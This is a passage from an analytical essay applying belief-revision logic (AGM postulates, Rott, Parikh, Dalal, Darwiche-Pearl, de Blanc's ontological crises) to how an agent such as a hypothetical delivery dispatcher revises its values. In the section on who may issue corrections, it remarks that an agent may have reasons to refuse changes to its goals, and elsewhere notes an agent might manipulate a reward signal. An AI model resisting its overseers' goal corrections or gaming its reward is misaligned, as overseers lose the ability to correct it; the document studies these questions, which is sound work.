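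White thought that Quine had not taken his own holism, the view that experience tests beliefs together rather than one by one, to its conclusion. In White's version, experience includes moral feelings and tests descriptive and normative statements together. Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, sets out White's main example, an argument about abortion. Its premises are that nobody ought to kill a human being, that a mother ended the life of the fetus she was carrying, and that every living fetus in a human womb is a human being. It follows that she did something she ought not to have done. If she doesn't feel that she did anything wrong, White thinks this feeling conflicts with her beliefs much as an unexpected litmus colour conflicts with a chemist's. She can restore consistency by giving up the moral principle, one of the descriptive premises or even a law of logic.

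Quine replied that feelings can't play this role. Science relies on *observation sentences*, such as "It's raining", which all speakers of a language immediately judge the same way when they have the same sensory stimulation. "That's outrageous" might pass this test when everyone sees somebody beating a disabled person. But people also apply the sentence to acts that look innocent unless one knows the background, so witnesses who know different things may disagree.

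White answered that this is a matter of degree. Scientists may say "That's green" because of an instrument reading that means nothing to most people, and Quine accepted that what counts as observation can vary with the community. He later also accepted that no adult's observation sentences are entirely free of theory. Sinclair concludes that Quine therefore had no reason in principle to exclude moral observation sentences, and suggests "That's bad", which a child can begin to learn directly from a parent's reactions. But Sinclair doesn't think White's feelings of obligation qualify, because they depend too heavily on other beliefs. They can support a moral judgment only as part of a larger body of beliefs and experience.

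Sinclair's argument shows that moral sentences can be easy to learn and agree on, but this doesn't answer Quine's main objection. Children in two communities could learn equally quickly to say "That's bad" about different acts, and watching the acts wouldn't show either community that its standard was wrong. But children who learn to expect dry weather from black clouds will see their mistake when it rains. Quine traced moral disagreement partly to differences in how communities reward and punish children.

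White's example still shows that a person's principle and feeling can conflict, and that the person then has to do something about it. The AGM postulates require only such a conflict, not that the new sentence be true, so Quine's objection doesn't prevent anyone from applying them to values. However, someone who revises a belief badly has a fair chance of finding out from later observations, while someone who revises a value badly may not, because they now judge the results partly by the revised value.

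### Where values behave differently from beliefs

No observation counts directly against a basic value. The dispatcher can observe that a road has flooded and infer that it can't keep its promise without endangering people, but this isn't evidence that endangering people is acceptable. If an agent has several basic values, though, its other values can take the place of evidence. If "keep every promise" repeatedly requires the dispatcher to endanger people, its concern for their safety is a reason to qualify that rule. A dispatcher that cared only about the number of deliveries would have no other value that could give it a reason to revise that one, however much harm it did.

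Correction would then have to come from outside the agent, which raises the question of who may issue it. The success postulate requires the agent to accept every new sentence. This is often reasonable for beliefs, since people don't choose what they see, but a new value usually comes from somebody. Haret and Wallner's *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* assumes that the input comes from "an authoritative source", which leaves open what gives a source authority. The dispatcher's owner, a customer and a hacker could all send it the sentence "promises matter more than safety", and the postulate would require the dispatcher to accept it from any of them. It isn't obvious that the dispatcher should accept it from even one of them, since an agent may have reasons to refuse changes to its goals.

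One could instead decide in advance who may change which values, as constitutions do, and apply the success postulate only to changes made with that authority. This seems the best reply, but the rule about authority is itself a norm. If nobody can revise it, the agent can never correct a mistake in it, but anyone who can revise it indirectly controls all the values it protects.

Logical closure is a third difficulty. A belief set contains all its own consequences, which is mostly harmless, because someone who believes that it's raining loses nothing by also believing that it's raining or snowing. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that commands are different. In standard logics of obligation, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, and burning the letter would fulfil the second duty. This does no harm while the first duty stands. But suppose the dispatcher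 must deliver a parcel, and so must deliver it or throw it in the river. If the customer then cancels the order, the AGM postulates allow a contraction that removes the first duty and keeps the second.

An agent can avoid this by revising only a list of explicit commitments, like the belief bases described earlier. Grüne-Yanoff gives a related reason to leave derived preferences out. Suppose two diners prefer both Afghan and Chinese food to Bangladeshi. The first has never compared Afghan with Chinese, while the second prefers Afghan. Both then come to prefer Bangladeshi to Afghan. The first diner only has to reverse one preference. The second must also give up either Afghan over Chinese or Chinese over Bangladeshi, because otherwise her preferences would form a circle. An agent with fewer stated preferences therefore has fewer that it might have to give up. But it still has to consider the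 consequences of its commitments, as the example of the council's bicycle permits shows.

Entrenchment also becomes ambiguous when applied to values. A belief's entrenchment reflects its usefulness, but a value can be entrenched because it's important or merely because it's hard to change, and it can be one without the other. A smoker may find a craving much harder to give up than a promise to a friend, yet consider the promise far more important. If entrenchment measures resistance to change, minimal change gives up the promise and keeps the craving. Entrenchment should therefore measure importance. But the agent has to judge importance by the values it already has, so if these are badly ordered, following the theory will preserve the bad order.

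Finally, agents value many things only as means, and these values should change with the facts. In an example by Lang and van der Torre, reported in *Preference Logic*, someone wants to eat a plate of sushi until they learn that the fish is old. They haven't lost any values, since they still want the same things from a meal.

Some logicians deal with this by modelling preferences in two layers, with a ranking of priorities underneath and preferences that follow from those priorities and the agent's beliefs. The encyclopedia describes Alice, who is looking for an apartment and cares more about price than neighbourhood. She believes one apartment is cheap but in a bad area. She thinks another is in a good area but doesn't know its price, so she prefers the first. When she learns that the second is also cheap, she switches. A count of changed preferences would include this switch, even though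 her priorities stayed the same. For an agent like this, it makes more sense to minimise changes to priorities and let preferences change freely.

In practice, however, the layers are hard to separate. As Alican explains, Quine held that moral training works partly by turning means into ends. People learn that one kind of event leads to another that they value, and they gradually come to value the first for its own sake. Suppose the dispatcher began to value punctuality only because customers liked it, then came to value punctuality itself. If customers stop caring, the dispatcher cannot tell from the value alone whether to drop it. Grüne-Yanoff counts forgotten reasons in favour of keeping old preferences, but forgetting the reasons also makes outdated preferences hard to recognise.

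### When a goal's concepts disappear

So far, the agent has been able to state its old values after the change, even if it no longer accepted them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that can't. An agent's *ontology* is its model of its environment, including the states it thinks the world can be in. If the agent defines its goal over those states and then adopts a better model, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

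For example, a programmer might tell an agent that understands classical physics to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and might not appear in the model at all. The agent has learned nothing that contradicts its goal, and the AGM operations don't cover this case because they work within a fixed language. But the agent can't keep its goal unchanged, because the goal assigns no value to the new model's states.

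Defining the goal by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, would avoid the problem, since the agent's possible perceptions stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the room, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate.

de Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. Suppose an agent believes that it's in a corridor with four places in a row. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

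The method looks for a map that gives, for each new place, the probability that it corresponds to each old one, and for a second map in the opposite direction. To test a pair of maps, the program translates a new place into the old model, predicts there what a step left or right would do, and translates the result back. If the maps are good, this prediction is close to what the new model predicts directly. The program makes the same comparison in reverse and also compares what the agent should see in each place. It measures every mismatch by KL divergence, which is how much one probability distribution differs from another, and adjusts the maps to make the total as small as it can.

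The value of a new place s is then the average value of the old places s′ it might correspond to:

U_new(s) = Σ m(s′ | s) × U_old(s′)

de Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. The first three columns of the table show the map, with tiny probabilities left out, and the value it gives each place for the original goal. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

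| New place | Corresponding old place | Value if the goal was old place 4 | Value if the goal was old place 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Under the translated version of the original goal, the agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The second goal translates less cleanly. The old agent gave credit for only one place, but the translated goal also gives about half credit for standing in the middle. Nobody chose this compromise, which arises because the map leaves uncertain where the extra place belongs. The programmer might have meant "one step from the left end" or "a third of the way along", which were the same place until the corridor grew.

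de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it takes too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. Another limitation follows from the requirement that the map depend only on the structure of the two models and not on their labels. Suppose the old model contained two rooms that looked identical and behaved identically under every action, and the agent's goal was to protect what was in one of them. A map that swapped the rooms would predict everything equally well, so the agent could end up guarding the wrong room.

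## Do the rules of belief revision forbid a complete rewrite?

No. An agent can satisfy all eight AGM postulates and still lose every commitment it had as soon as it accepts one sentence that contradicts any of them. The simplest rule with this effect is *full meet revision*:

- If φ is consistent with K, then K∗φ = K+φ.
- If φ contradicts K, then K∗φ = Cn(φ).

In the second case, the agent keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. Rott's *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* calls such a revision *amnesic*. The name "full meet" comes from the matching contraction, in which the agent keeps only what all the largest remaining subsets share, instead of selecting the best of them.

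Most of the postulates are easy to check. Cn(φ) contains all its own consequences, includes φ, is consistent if φ is, and doesn't depend on how φ is worded, so it satisfies K∗1, K∗2, K∗5 and K∗6. K∗3 and K∗4 constrain revision only when φ is consistent with K, and then they require plain expansion, which is what the rule prescribes. K∗7 and K∗8 hold if some ranking of situations produces the rule. Aravanis defines full meet revision by such a ranking, with K's situations at rank 0 and all others at rank 1.

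Suppose the delivery dispatcher, which is committed to keeping promises (p), not harming bystanders (h) and telling the truth (t), has this flat ranking. When it learns that a flooded road prevents it from keeping both p and h, six of the seven situations at rank 1 are consistent with this. Of those six, p holds in two, h in two and t in three. None of its commitments holds in all six, so the dispatcher keeps none of them, not even t, which had nothing to do with the road.

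Other rankings make the agent give up more. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision*, point out that an agent who believes a and b, and then learns that a is false, may conclude that b is false too without breaking any postulate. Likewise, if "not p, not h, not t" is the only situation at rank 1, the dispatcher will respond to the flooded road by rejecting all three commitments. When the new sentence contradicts K, any consistent belief set that contains the sentence is a permissible result, because the agent will adopt that set if its situations are at rank 1 and the rest are at rank 2. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, conclude that the AGM postulates place no limits on what an agent may forget in such a case.

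The contradiction can be about something trivial. If the dispatcher also believes that the depot opens at seven and then learns that it opens at eight, full meet revision removes its commitments to promises, safety and truth. The postulates protect old commitments when the new information is consistent with everything the agent already believes, but a theory of revision is needed mainly for cases where it isn't.

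### Why minimal change doesn't rule it out

Rott's title echoes Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". The dogmas he examines are that an agent should change its beliefs as little as possible when it accepts something new, and that it should give up its least entrenched beliefs when it has a choice. Rott claims that AGM theories don't follow these principles, although their supporters, including Rott himself, had often said that they do. He doesn't argue that the principles are bad advice.

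Rott argues against the first dogma by considering all the *candidate revisions* of K by φ, meaning the consistent, logically closed sets that contain φ. A natural way to compare two candidates is by the sentences each one adds to K or removes from it. If one candidate's changes were a proper subset of the other's, it would clearly be the smaller change. Rott's Observation 1 is that this never happens when φ contradicts K.

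The proof is short. Let K′ and K″ be different candidates, named so that K″ contains some sentence ψ that K′ lacks.

- "¬φ or ψ" is in K, because K contains ¬φ, and in K″, because K″ contains ψ. It can't be in K′, because K′ contains φ and would then have to contain ψ. So K′ differs from K on this sentence, but K″ doesn't.
- "φ and ψ" is in K″. It isn't in K′, which lacks ψ, or in K, which contains ¬φ. So K″ differs from K on this sentence, but K′ doesn't.

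So neither collection contains the other. For example, a dispatcher that gives up only p still accepts "(p and h) or t", which an amnesic dispatcher loses. It also accepts "t, and not both p and h", which neither the original nor the amnesic dispatcher accepts.

That gain looks like a technicality, since it only joins the news to an old commitment. Counting the sentences lost and gained doesn't help either, because the total is 128 for every candidate revision. With three basic sentences, the dispatcher's language can express 256 sentences with different meanings, one for each set of situations, and the dispatcher originally accepts 128 of them. If it gives up only p, it loses 64 sentences and gains 64. If it forgets everything, it loses 126 and gains 2.

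Rott concludes that the first dogma is no use as a guide. If no candidate is a smaller change than any other, the agent may pick any of them. If it cautiously keeps only what all the candidates share, every revision that contradicts K becomes amnesic.

One defence is to compare contractions instead, since AGM revision is a contraction followed by an addition. A contraction only removes sentences, so one can compare contractions by what they remove. Rott replies that the comparison doesn't carry over to revision. An agent that gives up less before it adds φ also ends up with more sentences it didn't hold before, and there is no reason to call that result closer to the original.

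The recovery postulate doesn't rule out a complete rewrite, because full meet contraction satisfies it. The dispatcher keeps the conditional "if p and h, then t", which would restore t if p∧h were added back. But in a revision the dispatcher adds ¬(p∧h), so the conditional can't restore t.

Two of Rott's results weaken another defence, that only true beliefs are worth preserving. He proves that an agent can minimise its loss of true beliefs only by forming an opinion on every question, and that an agent correcting an error always loses some truths unless it learns the whole truth at once. Suppose the dispatcher wrongly believes that the coast road is open, and therefore accepts "the coast road is open or the mayor is left-handed". If the mayor is left-handed, this second belief is true, but the dispatcher loses it on learning about the flood. Nobody would miss such a truth, which suggests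 that the mistake is to treat every consequence of a belief as worth keeping. Applying this defence to values would also require an account of what makes a commitment true.

Rott's Observation 2 concerns the second dogma. He gives his example in letters, but it could describe a dispatcher that believes the depot is standing and Mill Street is closed:

| Rank | Depot | Mill Street |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | standing | closed |
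| 1 | standing | open |
| 2 | burned down | closed |
| 3 | burned down | open |

The dispatcher then learns that the depot has burned down. This contradicts its beliefs "the street is closed" and "if the street is closed, the depot is standing" taken together. The first fails at rank 1 and the second only at rank 2, so the first is less entrenched. But in the lowest-ranked situation with a burned depot, the street is closed, so the dispatcher keeps the less entrenched belief and gives up the more entrenched one. This is sensible because a fire would probably close the street, and the dispatcher accepted the conditional only because it thought the depot was standing.

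Such cases are common. Rott proves that every revision that isn't amnesic has one, provided the new sentence is consistent and contradicts a belief more entrenched than the agent's least entrenched ones. The dogma does hold when the two conflicting beliefs are together equivalent to the negation of the new sentence, as p and h are.

Defenders of minimal change can appeal to the theorems that match the postulates with rankings. If every AGM agent moves to the lowest-ranked situations that fit the news, it seems to be minimising something. Rott answers that the postulates contain no preference for small changes when the news contradicts the agent's beliefs, so a theorem about them can't supply one. The rankings may be only technical devices, and one could turn them upside down and speak of the farthest situations instead of the nearest. The agent also has to treat all the situations at the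 chosen rank equally, and with a flat ranking this makes it forget everything. Rott also rejects minimising changes to the ranking itself, because of its effects over several revisions.

### What protects an unrelated commitment?

The dispatcher loses t under full meet revision because K contains all the consequences of its commitments. One of them is "if t, then p and h", which follows from p∧h alone. Together with t, this conditional implies p∧h, so the dispatcher has to give up at least one of the two. Full meet revision treats all the options alike, so the dispatcher keeps neither.

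A belief base avoids this problem because it leaves out such derived sentences. The largest parts of the list {p, h, t} that don't imply p∧h are {p, t} and {h, t}, and both contain t. So even a dispatcher that keeps only what these parts share will keep its commitment to truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general principle as a postulate called *relevance*, which lets an agent remove a sentence from its list only if that sentence, together with others on the list, helps to imply the claim the agent has to give up.

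The drawback is that the result depends on how someone wrote the list. Suppose it has two items, "keep promises and tell the truth" and "do not harm bystanders". A dispatcher that gives up the first item gives up telling the truth as well as keeping promises. Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, finds it counter-intuitive that a revision should come out differently for the list {a, b} than for the single sentence "a and b". One can reply that the division shows which commitments stand on their own. But then whoever writes the list has to divide it with future conflicts in mind, which people who write instructions as bullet points probably seldom do.

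Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, proposed a condition that applies to whole belief sets, however one writes them down. He imagines believing that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, then meeting Susan and finding that she isn't beautiful. His beliefs about Barbara should stay the same, unless he thought, for example, that she had made her money as Susan's agent. Property of this kind, where a change on one subject leaves unrelated subjects untouched, is called *locality*. Parikh's version is axiom P:

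Suppose a set of beliefs K contains everything that follows from x and y, where x and y have no basic sentences in common. If a new belief φ is in the language of x, then revising K by φ means revising the consequences of x within that language and then adding y: K∗φ = (Cn(x) ∗′ φ) + y. The revised set therefore still contains y.

Here ∗′ is a revision rule for the language of x alone. The agent revises the part of its beliefs that the news is about and leaves the rest unchanged. Parikh proves that every belief set has a unique finest division into unrelated parts. The dispatcher's set divides into p, h and t, and the news about the road concerns only p and h, so the agent keeps t.

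Axiom P also requires "not p, h, t" to rank below "not p, h, not t", because the second situation departs from K in the same way as the first and also on truth. A dispatcher that ranks the two situations equally, treating the failure of both promises and truth like the failure of promises alone, therefore violates the axiom. Parikh had doubts about the last two AGM postulates and left them out, but Aravanis and colleagues report that axiom P is compatible with all eight.

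The axiom limits how far a rewrite can spread but doesn't prevent one. To show that agents can satisfy the axiom, Parikh describes an agent that forgets everything in the affected part and keeps the rest. In the dispatcher's case, this agent would lose p and h. Parikh notes that an agent could use a gentler rule there, but the axiom doesn't require it. If the news concerned all three commitments, the dispatcher could still lose all of them.

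Locality also depends on the choice of basic sentences, even when the alternatives can express exactly the same beliefs. Parikh gives the example of his children, Vikram and Uma, who have gone to a movie. He believes that neither is home, then learns that Uma is. If the basic sentences are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", then by axiom P he should go on believing that Vikram is out. If they are "Uma is home" and "Vikram and Uma are both home or both out", he should conclude that Vikram is home too.

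Bob, who expected Ms Smith to vote with her party, has the same problem. If the party's position and her vote are separate basic sentences, axiom P requires him to keep expecting her to vote for the subsidy after he learns that the party opposes it. So someone has to decide in advance which subjects are separate. This can be hard with values, since truthfulness and promise-keeping might be two commitments or two forms of one.

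Dalal's solution is to rank situations by their distance from K. The distance is the smallest number of basic sentences whose truth value must change to turn a situation that fits K into the one being ranked. The agent moves to the nearest situations in which the new sentence is true. For the dispatcher, these are "not p, h, t" and "p, not h, t", each one change away. The dispatcher therefore keeps t and concludes that exactly one of p and h holds. Dalal's rule satisfies all eight postulates and axiom P.

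However, the rule gives every basic sentence the same weight, so the dispatcher can't rank safety above promises. The weights also change with the vocabulary, so describing a value in more detail can make it count for more. Suppose a designer replaces "do not harm bystanders" with separate commitments about pedestrians and cyclists, and the delivery would endanger both. Giving up safety now takes two changes, while giving up promises still takes one, so the dispatcher gives up promises. Dalal's method also requires repeated consistency checks, which can take impractically long for large sets of beliefs.

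The rules so far give the dispatcher very different results:

| Rule | What remains of p, h and t |
|---|---|
| Full meet revision of the belief set | none of them |
| Full meet revision of the list {p, h, t} | t |
| Parikh's construction | t |
| Dalal's distance | t, and either p or h |
| The earlier ranking, in which harm counts double | h and t |

The first rule and the last two satisfy all eight postulates, but the dispatcher keeps nothing under one of these rules and two commitments under another. So the postulates alone don't protect a commitment unrelated to the news. That protection has to come from the ordering, from an added locality condition or from the way the agent lists its commitments.

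Locality creates another problem for an agent that expects to revise more than once. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four influential postulates for sequences of revisions. In *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision*, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020) prove that no AGM revision rule can always satisfy axiom P together with even one of these postulates. Dalal's rule therefore violates all four. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams attribute the conflict partly to Darwiche and Pearl's postulates, because many of the examples that motivated them are really about whether two subjects are related. In one example, someone believes that a woman is smart and rich, hears that she isn't smart, and then hears that she is smart after all. The AGM postulates allow this person to stop believing that she is rich, but axiom P is enough to prevent it.

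## What is lost when one minimal change follows another?

The AGM postulates describe single revisions, but an agent that changes step by step makes many of them in a row. The postulates determine the result for one kind of sequence, in which the agent learns φ and then ψ, and ψ is consistent with everything it believes after learning φ.

- By K∗7 and K∗8, learning both at once gives K∗(φ∧ψ) = (K∗φ)+ψ.
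- By K∗3 and K∗4, with K∗φ as the starting set, learning them in turn gives (K∗φ)∗ψ = (K∗φ)+ψ.

So one combined change and two successive changes lead to the same beliefs. In *Parallel Belief Revision*, Delgrande and Jin (2012) agree with Nayak and colleagues' earlier remark that this is the only interesting thing the AGM approach implies about sequences of changes.

When ψ contradicts the result of the first step, what survives can depend on the order of the messages. Take the delivery dispatcher, whose ranking counts one point against a situation for a broken promise, one for a lie and two for a harmed bystander. Suppose it receives two messages, one saying that the flooded road rules out keeping both p and h, and one from its owner insisting that promises do bind it (p). If both arrive together, the dispatcher moves to the lowest-ranked situation that fits them, "p, not h, t", and gives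 up safety. If the news about the road arrives first, the dispatcher gives up p, and the owner's message then contradicts its new set. It might end up with "p, not h, t" again, or it might return to p, h and t and forget about the road. If the owner's message arrives first, the dispatcher learns nothing new from it, and may then give up p when it learns about the road.

The postulates don't determine which of these outcomes occurs because they fix only the lowest rank of the agent's new ranking. Also, the theorems are about beliefs, so applying them to the dispatcher means interpreting a message as an instruction or a discovery about what binds the agent.

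### Giving up two commitments

Order matters in contraction too. In *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation*, Chandler and Booth (2025) reject the obvious proposal that giving up two sentences together means giving up one and then the other, because different orders can give different results and there seems to be no principled reason to prefer one.

For example, suppose only promises and truth are at stake. The dispatcher ranks "both bind me" at 0, "only truth" at 1, "neither" at 2 and "only promises" at 3. To give up a commitment, it adds to rank 0 the lowest-ranked situation in which that commitment fails, and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. If it gives up truth first, it adds "neither". Promises also fail there, so it has now given up both commitments, but it still holds that if truth binds it, promises do too. If it gives up promises first, it adds "only truth" and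 then "neither", and no longer holds that conditional.

Giving up the single sentence "p or t" would avoid the problem of order, but it would remove too much. Someone can stop believing that promises bind them and that truth does, while still believing that at least one of them does. Chandler and Booth favour a rule under which the agent keeps exactly the beliefs that would survive each contraction on its own. With the dispatcher's usual ranking, this leaves the three possibilities "p, h, t", "not p, h, t" and "p, h, not t". The dispatcher then gives up p and t but keeps h and "p or t".

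### Three ways to change a ranking

To handle sequences, a rule has to produce a new ranking as well as a new set of beliefs. Three rules do this in different ways when the agent learns φ:

- *Natural revision*, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, moves the lowest-ranked situations that fit φ below all others and changes nothing else.
- *Lexicographic revision*, which Nayak introduced, moves every situation that fits φ below every situation that doesn't. It keeps the old order within each group.
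- *Restrained revision* comes from Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*. It moves the same situations to the bottom as natural revision. Among the rest it only breaks ties, so that if two situations share a rank and one of them fits φ, that one goes lower.

Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all give the same beliefs after one message. They differ only in how they rank the other situations, which can affect what the agent believes after the next message. After the news about the road, natural and restrained revision both place "p, h, t" just above the new lowest situation. When the owner then insists on promises, the dispatcher returns to p, h and t, as if it had never heard about the road. Lexicographic revision instead ranks every situation that fits the news below "p, h, t", so the dispatcher ends up with "p, not h, t".

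If the owner's message comes first, lexicographic revision gives the same result, but natural and restrained revision leave the dispatcher with "not p, h, t". Under these two rules, whether the dispatcher keeps its promises depends on which message comes last.

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argue that the AGM postulates are too weak to preserve an agent's conditional beliefs (what it would believe if it learned something further). They add four postulates, each corresponding to a condition on the ranking. K now stands for the agent's whole state, including its ranking, because two agents with the same beliefs can rank the other situations differently.

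| | In symbols | What happens to the ranking when the agent learns φ |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If ψ implies φ, then (K∗φ)∗ψ = K∗ψ | Situations that fit φ keep their order among themselves. |
| DP2 | If ψ implies ¬φ, then (K∗φ)∗ψ = K∗ψ | Situations that don't fit φ keep their order among themselves. |
| DP3 | If φ ∈ K∗ψ, then φ ∈ (K∗φ)∗ψ | A situation that fits φ and was more plausible than one that doesn't stays more plausible. |
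| DP4 | If ¬φ ∉ K∗ψ, then ¬φ ∉ (K∗φ)∗ψ | A situation that fits φ and was at least as plausible as one that doesn't stays at least as plausible. |

Under DP1, a vague message becomes redundant once a more specific one arrives. Under DP2, when two messages contradict each other, the later one prevails and the earlier one has no remaining effect. DP3 and DP4 prevent a message from undermining itself. All three rules satisfy all four postulates. Within the limits the postulates set, natural revision changes the ranking the least and lexicographic revision changes it the most.

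### One item or several?

DP2 is the most disputed of the four postulates. In a standard counterexample by Konieczny and Pino Pérez, someone who knows nothing about an electric circuit learns that its adder and its multiplier both work, then learns that the multiplier doesn't. The second message contradicts the first, so under DP2 the person must respond as if they had never heard the first. They therefore stop believing that the adder works, too. In Delgrande and Jin's more extreme version, an agent with no other beliefs learns a trillion facts as one long conjunction, later corrects one of them, and loses all the rest.

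They nevertheless defend DP2, because sometimes this is the right response. If one person vouched for both components and turns out to be wrong about the multiplier, it may be wise to discard everything that person said. In their view, the trouble is that a single sentence can't show whether it carries one item of information or several. They therefore let an agent revise by a set of sentences. Learning the set {adder works, multiplier works} gives the same beliefs as learning the conjunction, but a different ranking:

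- After the conjunction, "both work" is at rank 0 and the other three situations share rank 1.
- After the set, "both work" is at rank 0, the two situations with one working component can share rank 1, and "neither works" is at rank 2.

When the multiplier fails, the lowest remaining situation in the second ranking is the one where the adder still works.

Delgrande and Jin go further and require that when some members of a set are given up, the rest be kept whenever that is logically consistent. Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, show that this requirement is too strong. Suppose a friend has made sure that the adder works if and only if the multiplier does. If the multiplier fails, we should doubt that the adder works, even though "the adder works and the multiplier doesn't" is logically consistent.

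Their alternative is to revise the ranking by each member of the set separately, merge the results, and then revise by the conjunction. One way to merge rankings is to collect the lowest situations from all of them into one rank, delete those situations from every ranking, and repeat. If each step uses natural revision, an agent that starts with no opinions keeps its belief in the adder, but one that starts by ranking "both or neither" below the other situations gives it up, as it should. If each step used lexicographic revision instead, even the second agent would keep the belief.

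On the commitment reading, a designer who tells the dispatcher "be truthful and punctual" in one instruction risks losing truthfulness when someone later cancels punctuality. Two instructions are safer if the values are separate. How a designer divides a list of commitments also affects what belief bases preserve, but on the commitment reading the division matters even for an agent that draws every consequence of its commitments.

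### The red bird

The best-known argument against natural revision is an example by Darwiche and Pearl. Someone sees a strange animal that looks like a bird, and as it comes closer they see that it is red. Then an expert examines it and says it isn't a bird. Most people would still believe that it is red.

The four situations are a red bird (BR), a bird of another colour (B), a red animal that isn't a bird (R) and an animal that is neither red nor a bird (N). The observer starts with no opinion, so all four share a rank. In the table, a comma joins situations of equal rank, and situations to the left of "<" are more plausible than those to the right.

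| Latest message | Natural | Lexicographic | Restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | BR, B, R, N | BR, B, R, N | BR, B, R, N |
| bird | BR, B < R, N | BR, B < R, N | BR, B < R, N |
| red | BR < B < R, N | BR < R < B < N | BR < B < R < N |
| not a bird | R, N < BR < B | R < N < BR < B | R < BR < B < N |

In the last row, natural revision leaves R and N tied for the lowest rank, so the observer no longer has any opinion about the colour. The other two rules leave only R at the lowest rank, so the observer still believes the animal is red.

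The loss happens in the third row. The four situations form six pairs, and when the observer learns "red", natural revision changes the order of one pair, restrained revision changes two and lexicographic revision changes three. Natural revision changes the ranking least, but it is the only rule under which the observer loses the belief about colour. It separates red from non-red birds but leaves R and N tied, so the observer never forms the conditional belief that the animal would be red even if it weren't a bird. Jin and Thielscher call this *implicit dependence*, because the belief about colour now depends on the belief about species for no reason.

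Natural revision satisfies all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates, so they can't prevent this. Jin and Thielscher, and independently Booth and Meyer, propose a stronger condition:

If ¬φ ∉ K∗ψ, then φ ∈ (K∗φ)∗ψ.

Before the observer saw the colour, learning "not a bird" wouldn't have led them to believe "not red", so the condition requires "red" to survive. In the ranking, if two situations share a rank and only one fits φ, that one must become strictly more plausible than the other. Natural revision violates this condition, while lexicographic and restrained revision satisfy it.

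Forgetting is sometimes sensible. In *Iterated belief revision*, Liberatore (2025) describes a hunter who believes a red bird is in a thicket because a postman reported one. If the hunter finds no bird there, the report of its colour no longer matters either. Natural revision suits messages that matter only while current beliefs hold.

Values seldom work like that. Suppose a new dispatcher has no commitments and receives the instructions "keep promises", then "tell the truth", then "promises don't bind you". The rankings are the same as in the table, with "promises" in place of "bird" and "truth" in place of "red". Under natural revision, cancelling the dispatcher's commitment to promises also removes its unrelated commitment to truth. The dispatcher would have kept its commitment to truth if it had received that instruction first. Which commitments survive therefore depends on the order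 in which the dispatcher acquired them, and that order may have nothing to do with their importance.

### Barney and the respect for old beliefs

Rott gives an example where natural revision keeps too much. An agent believes that Barney is either French or Flemish. It learns that he isn't French, and then that he isn't Flemish. The sensible conclusion is that he is neither. Assuming nobody is both, the rankings under natural revision are:

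1. At the start: French, Flemish < neither.
2. After "not French": Flemish < French < neither.
3. After "not Flemish": French < Flemish < neither.

The agent concludes that Barney is French, although it has just heard that he isn't. It gives up the second-newest message to keep an old belief that the two messages together refute. Lexicographic revision would have put "neither" below "French" at the second step, so the agent would have concluded that Barney is neither.

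Rott generalises from such cases in Observation 3. If an agent's state includes the ordering that guides its revisions, and the agent changes that ordering as little as possible when new information contradicts its beliefs, the results are unacceptable because they violate *temporal coherence*. Temporal coherence requires an agent to treat the recency of information systematically. Under natural revision, the agent always accepts the newest message but holds it more weakly than its other beliefs, so it gives up that message first in the next conflict.

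In *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief* (1999), Rott developed a conservative theory without K∗7 and K∗8 and found that it shares this weakness with Boutilier's. The weakness therefore doesn't come from those two postulates.

A version of the Barney case for commitments might involve a dispatcher that believes it owes its only Sunday delivery to either the hospital or the school. Its owner says that it doesn't owe the delivery to the hospital and, a week later, that it doesn't owe it to the school. The dispatcher then concludes that it owes the delivery to the hospital, which is plainly a failure to follow instructions. But Rott's general complaint, that old beliefs get more respect than new ones, has less force for values, because a later instruction isn't better just for being later, whereas a later observation is often better evidence about an animal or about Barney.

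### When the newest message always wins

Lexicographic revision systematically favors recent messages, but it has a serious drawback. Any message survives the next one as long as the two are logically consistent, no matter what the agent believed before. Booth and Meyer object that this gives the agent's earlier state no influence over whether the message survives.

Jin and Thielscher give a moral example. Alice's parents taught her throughout her childhood that nobody who lies is good. After a first date with Bob, she believes he is good, but then a reliable friend tells her he is a liar. "Bob is good" and "Bob is a liar" are logically consistent, so under lexicographic revision Alice accepts both and gives up what her parents taught her. Jin and Thielscher think it at least as reasonable for her to give up her belief that Bob is good. She does give up that belief under both natural and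 restrained revision if she starts with her parents' principle and no opinion about Bob.

In a commitment set, this means the newest instruction outranks every older commitment. The dispatcher's ranking gave double weight to harm to bystanders, but lexicographic revision removed that protection after two consistent messages, one about a road and one about promises. The older priorities matter only among situations that fit the latest message equally well. This makes the agent easy to correct, but it also lets anyone who can send the last message corrupt it just as easily.

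Booth and Meyer offer restrained revision as a middle course, and they prove that it follows a simple formula. Say that φ and ψ *counteract* if an agent that learned either one alone would conclude that the other is false. Then

- (K∗φ)∗ψ = K∗ψ if φ and ψ counteract
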